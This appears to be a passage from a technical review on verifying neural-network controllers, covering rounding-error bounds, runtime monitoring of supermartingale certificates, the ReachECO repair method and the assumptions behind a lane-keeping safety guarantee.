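The most direct remedy is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 per cent. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

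Another approach encloses the rounding errors in intervals and passes the widened network to a mixed-integer linear program. *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and Yin, 2024) presents FMIPVerify, a tool that uses this approach. Solving such programs takes exponential time in the worst case. The test networks took images of only 7 × 7 pixels as input and were about a tenth the size of those in Murray's tests.

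Murray bounds the rounding error separately, layer by layer. If the error entering a layer is at most D, the error leaving it is at most αD + β. The factor α is slightly more than the most that the layer's weights can stretch a vector, and β is the new rounding error, which grows with the size of the numbers in the layer. The bound holds for every order of summation if no number becomes too large for the format, which the method also checks. The certificate then requires enough margin to cover both the change in the input and the rounding.

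The table shows how many test inputs the method certified. In the last certification column, measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network replace some of the worst-case estimates. The time per input is for the method without these measurements.

| Data set | Hidden layers | Certified, real arithmetic | Certified, 32-bit | Certified, 32-bit with measurements | One-off setup, seconds | Milliseconds per input |
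|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 8 of 128 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 6 | 2.0 |
| EMNIST characters | 8 of 512 | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% | 91 | 7.7 |
| HIGGS particle physics | 5 of 1024 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% | 192 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 512, 256 and 6 of 128 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% | 20 | 5.7 |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from its inputs, which are large compared with the changes under test. A network with the same hidden layers lost only 1.2 percentage points on a character-recognition task. The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, so an engineer who converts a network to a shorter number format to save time may lose the proof. The theory is machine-checked, but the Python program that applies it is not.

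### Carrying the error through the loop

A controller's rounding error feeds back into the plant, unlike a classifier's, which affects only a single answer. If the computed command is N(x) + e, where |e| ≤ E for every state x in the safe set, the rounding error e acts as an extra disturbance, like the estimation error of a camera network. Because the same state may always produce the same error, a sound analysis lets an adversary choose e at every step rather than treating it as random noise.

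For the lane-keeping network, E can be worked out by hand. The program first computes x + 1, which lies between 0 and 2. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding changes the result by at most 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006, and the remaining operations are exact while the vehicle is in the lane. (If the vehicle is less than 0.00000006 right of centre, x + 1 rounds to 1 and the command is exactly 0.) In 16-bit arithmetic with 11 significant bits, the limit on the rounding error is 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005.

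Rounding errors, like camera errors, shift the vehicle's position by at most 1.25E. With Gaussian noise, rounding can therefore cause a failure only if the ideal vehicle comes within 1.25E of the edge. Over 100 steps, rounding adds less than one in ten million to the failure probability in 32-bit arithmetic and less than one in a thousand in 16-bit arithmetic.

Other methods can account for the error in the same way. A finite model widens the range of positions before noise by E. For a supermartingale certificate V, the error can raise the expected next value by at most L_V × E, where L_V is the largest slope of V. The reach-avoid certificate for this loop has L_V = 990 and a smallest expected decrease of about 0.06. By this bound, the 32-bit error reduces that decrease by at most 0.00006. The 16-bit error could reduce it by 0.48, so the check fails. However, recalculating the expected value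 directly shows that the 16-bit error raises it by only about 0.003.

Some implementation errors are much larger than rounding errors. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes an "embedding gap" between the numbers that a network processes and the physical quantities in the surrounding program. Suppose half the lane is 1.75 metres wide, and the software passes the offset to the network in metres instead of half-widths. Checking the network alone cannot reveal this error. Near the centre, the command becomes −1.75x and the loop becomes −0.55x + w. The vehicle still settles, but with |w| ≤ 0.1 it can stray 0.22 from the centre, so the proved limit of 0.125 no longer holds.

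### Assumptions that stop holding

A loop can also match its model at first and drift from it later. In the Gaussian lane-keeping loop, the probability of surviving 100 steps is 0.90. If stronger winds raise the standard deviation of the disturbance from 0.3 to 0.35, that probability falls to about 0.60. If worn tyres make an uncorrected offset grow by 40 per cent per step instead of 20, it falls to about 0.80. Missed deadlines can reduce it even more, especially when they occur in bursts.

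Some assumptions are easy to check while the system runs. A counter can detect two missed deadlines in a row, and if the model limits disturbances to 0.1, a simple comparison can detect a larger one. Assumed probabilities are harder to check because a single strong gust is compatible with almost any distribution.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, test the certificate itself. Their monitor observes the successive states of one running system, calculates how V changes, and checks whether these changes still satisfy, on average, the certificate's expected-change condition. It does not require a model of the true dynamics. Because V may rise by chance at any single step, the monitor has to accumulate evidence across steps.

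In the lane-keeping loop, V(x) = x² gives a poor failure bound but a simple test. According to the model, the average of x(k+1)² is 0.04x(k)² + 0.09. The monitor scores each step by

W = [x(k+1)² − 0.04x(k)² − 0.09] / 0.13.

The divisor keeps W at or above −1 in the lane. As long as the condition holds, the average score is at most 0.

The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of it on each step, which multiplies the capital by 1 + λW. With λ = 0.1, a move from 0 to 0.6 multiplies it by 1.21, and a move from 0 to 0.1 multiplies it by 0.94. The monitor must set λ before it reads the next state, but can use earlier scores to do so. If the condition holds, the capital does not grow on average for any such choice of λ, so it is itself a nonnegative supermartingale. By the maximal inequality behind reach-avoid certificates, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20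 is at most 1/20. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5 per cent, however long the system runs.

An alarm may be right much less than 95 per cent of the time. If only one vehicle in a thousand has changed, up to 50 of the others may raise false alarms. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, since stronger wind, worn tyres and late commands can all increase x². Even a correct alarm shows only that the certificate no longer supports the guarantee, and the vehicle may still be safe enough.

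### What a silent monitor can miss

An alarm is stronger evidence that the certificate's condition fails than the absence of an alarm is that it holds. Giacobbe and colleagues changed several systems so that the condition failed, and ran each 50 times. One monitor chose its stakes by weighting all remembered scores equally, and another gave more weight to scores from nearby states. The delays are medians, measured in observations.

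| Change | Observations in violation | Alarms, equal weights | Alarms, nearby states favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50, delay 3043 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50, delay 732 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50, delay 28,507 |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 19 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
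| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 of 50, delay 2241 | 50 of 50, delay 2264 |

The equal-weight monitor missed every change to the building because the condition failed in some states but held on average along the run. The slightly weakened linear controller violated the condition at every step, yet most runs produced no alarm because the effect was small compared with the noise. A monitor also provides no information about states the system hasn't visited.

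An alarm may also come too late. Suppose the disturbance in the lane-keeping loop has a standard deviation of 0.35 from the start. Any test with a 5 per cent false-alarm probability needs at least 113 steps on average to detect this, even if its designer knows the new value in advance. Over 113 steps, the vehicle leaves the lane with probability 0.44. Monitoring is more useful when the risk per step is small and the change is large.

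The choice of certificate also affects monitoring. The certificate that is 0 throughout the lane and 1 outside gave a better failure bound than cosh, but it changes only when the vehicle leaves the lane, so its monitor can't give advance warning. If the monitor gets its states from the same camera network as the controller, it will compute x² as 0, the lowest possible value, whenever the network wrongly reports an offset of 0.

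### Repairing a controller that fails its check

When verification fails before deployment, the engineer can change the controller. Blocking the last unsafe command is often not enough, because by then a car may already be going too fast to stop. Retraining can correct the error but may introduce new ones elsewhere.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use the failed analysis to find a small change. Their controllers learn by gradient descent, like other neural networks, but divide the states into cells and give one fixed command in each. The method, ReachECO, works as follows:

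1. It computes reachable sets forwards until some set can become unsafe.
2. It searches for other commands that keep this set safe. If there are none, it goes back a step and looks for a command that allows a safe continuation one step longer.
3. A solver chooses one command per cell so that all the requirements found so far hold together, and tries to stay close to the original controller.
4. The forward analysis resumes at the earliest step that the change could affect.

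If ReachECO returns a controller, that controller has passed the reachability analysis, either for the chosen horizon or for all time. Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved that they never hit a car ahead that drives at constant speed. When given the region in which a collision is unavoidable, it took 2 seconds on average and changed 8 per cent of the commands, compared with 25 seconds and 97 per cent for a loop of retraining and verification. When not given that region, ReachECO took 19 seconds and changed 13 per cent, and the controllers' average reward still rose. A retraining method with the same limited information produced no controller that was safe in every simulated run.

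ReachECO also certified three controllers for a spacecraft-docking task from the ARCH-COMP competition. For the one with the most unsafe moves, it changed 3309 cells, less than a thousandth of a per cent of the total. In a third task, a simulated car had no failures in 1000 runs, but the analysis found a possible failure after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and obtained a proof. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether those cells were dangerous in rare cases or only looked dangerous because the analysis was conservative. All these systems have few state variables, and the backward search takes a lot of computation over long horizons.

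A repaired controller has to be verified again because its new commands may send the plant to states that the old analysis did not cover. Corrections for two separate failures may also require different commands in the same cell. ReachECO therefore repeats the check after every change. For comparison, Kresse and colleagues patched a ReLU network with an existing repair method. The patch changed only 1.2 per cent of the commands, but the verifier did not support the patched network's structure, so the repair ended without a certificate.

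The new check also has to cover every assumption that matters. With the weakened lane-keeping network, u = −0.1x, and |w| ≤ 0.1, a vehicle more than about 0.82 from the centre can leave the lane in one step. One possible repair is to command a full correction of 1 towards the centre whenever |x| exceeds 0.8. The vehicle then stays in its lane forever if every command is on time. But from 0.81, the full correction takes the vehicle to −0.03. If the next command misses its deadline, the full correction is held and takes the vehicle to −1.03, outside the lane, even without any disturbance. The original network, u = −x, tolerates such a miss.

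### The assumptions behind one guarantee

An example guarantee for the original network is that a vehicle that starts at the centre of its lane is inside the lane at each of the next 100 samples with probability at least 0.87.

To derive it, suppose that the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.01. Together with the much smaller rounding error, this shifts the vehicle by at most 1.25 × 0.01 = 0.0125. The real vehicle is therefore safe whenever the ideal one stays within 0.9875 of the centre. Summed over the 100 samples, the probability that the ideal vehicle is beyond this limit is 0.126, so it stays within the limit at all of them with probability at least 0.874.

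| Assumption or step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| In the lane, the network computes −x | Proved | Linear bounds, which are exact there |
| Rounding changes the command by at most 0.00000006 | Proved | Analysis of 32-bit arithmetic |
| Errors of 0.01 per step shift the vehicle by at most 0.0125 | Proved | The loop removes four fifths of any difference per step |
| The ideal vehicle stays within 0.9875 with probability at least 0.87 | Proved | Sum of 100 Gaussian risks |
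| The installed program runs this network with the right units | Measured | Comparison with the model on test inputs |
| The sensor error is at most 0.01 | Measured | Comparison with a more accurate sensor |
| Disturbances are independent and Gaussian | Measured | Recorded drives |
| Their standard deviation is 0.3 | Measured, then monitored | Recorded drives, then the test on x² |
| An uncorrected offset grows by a fifth per step | Measured, then monitored | Test drives, then the test on x² |
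| Every command is on time | Monitored | Counter of missed deadlines |
| The vehicle starts at the centre | Monitored | Check before the controller takes over |

The measured rows need the most caution. If the sensor stays within its error limit in only 99.9 per cent of samples, the chance of at least one larger error in 100 samples can reach 0.1, and the guarantee drops to 0.77. The Gaussian assumption is also hard to test for disturbances above 0.8, which cause many of the failures, because a record of 1000 steps contains only about eight such disturbances.
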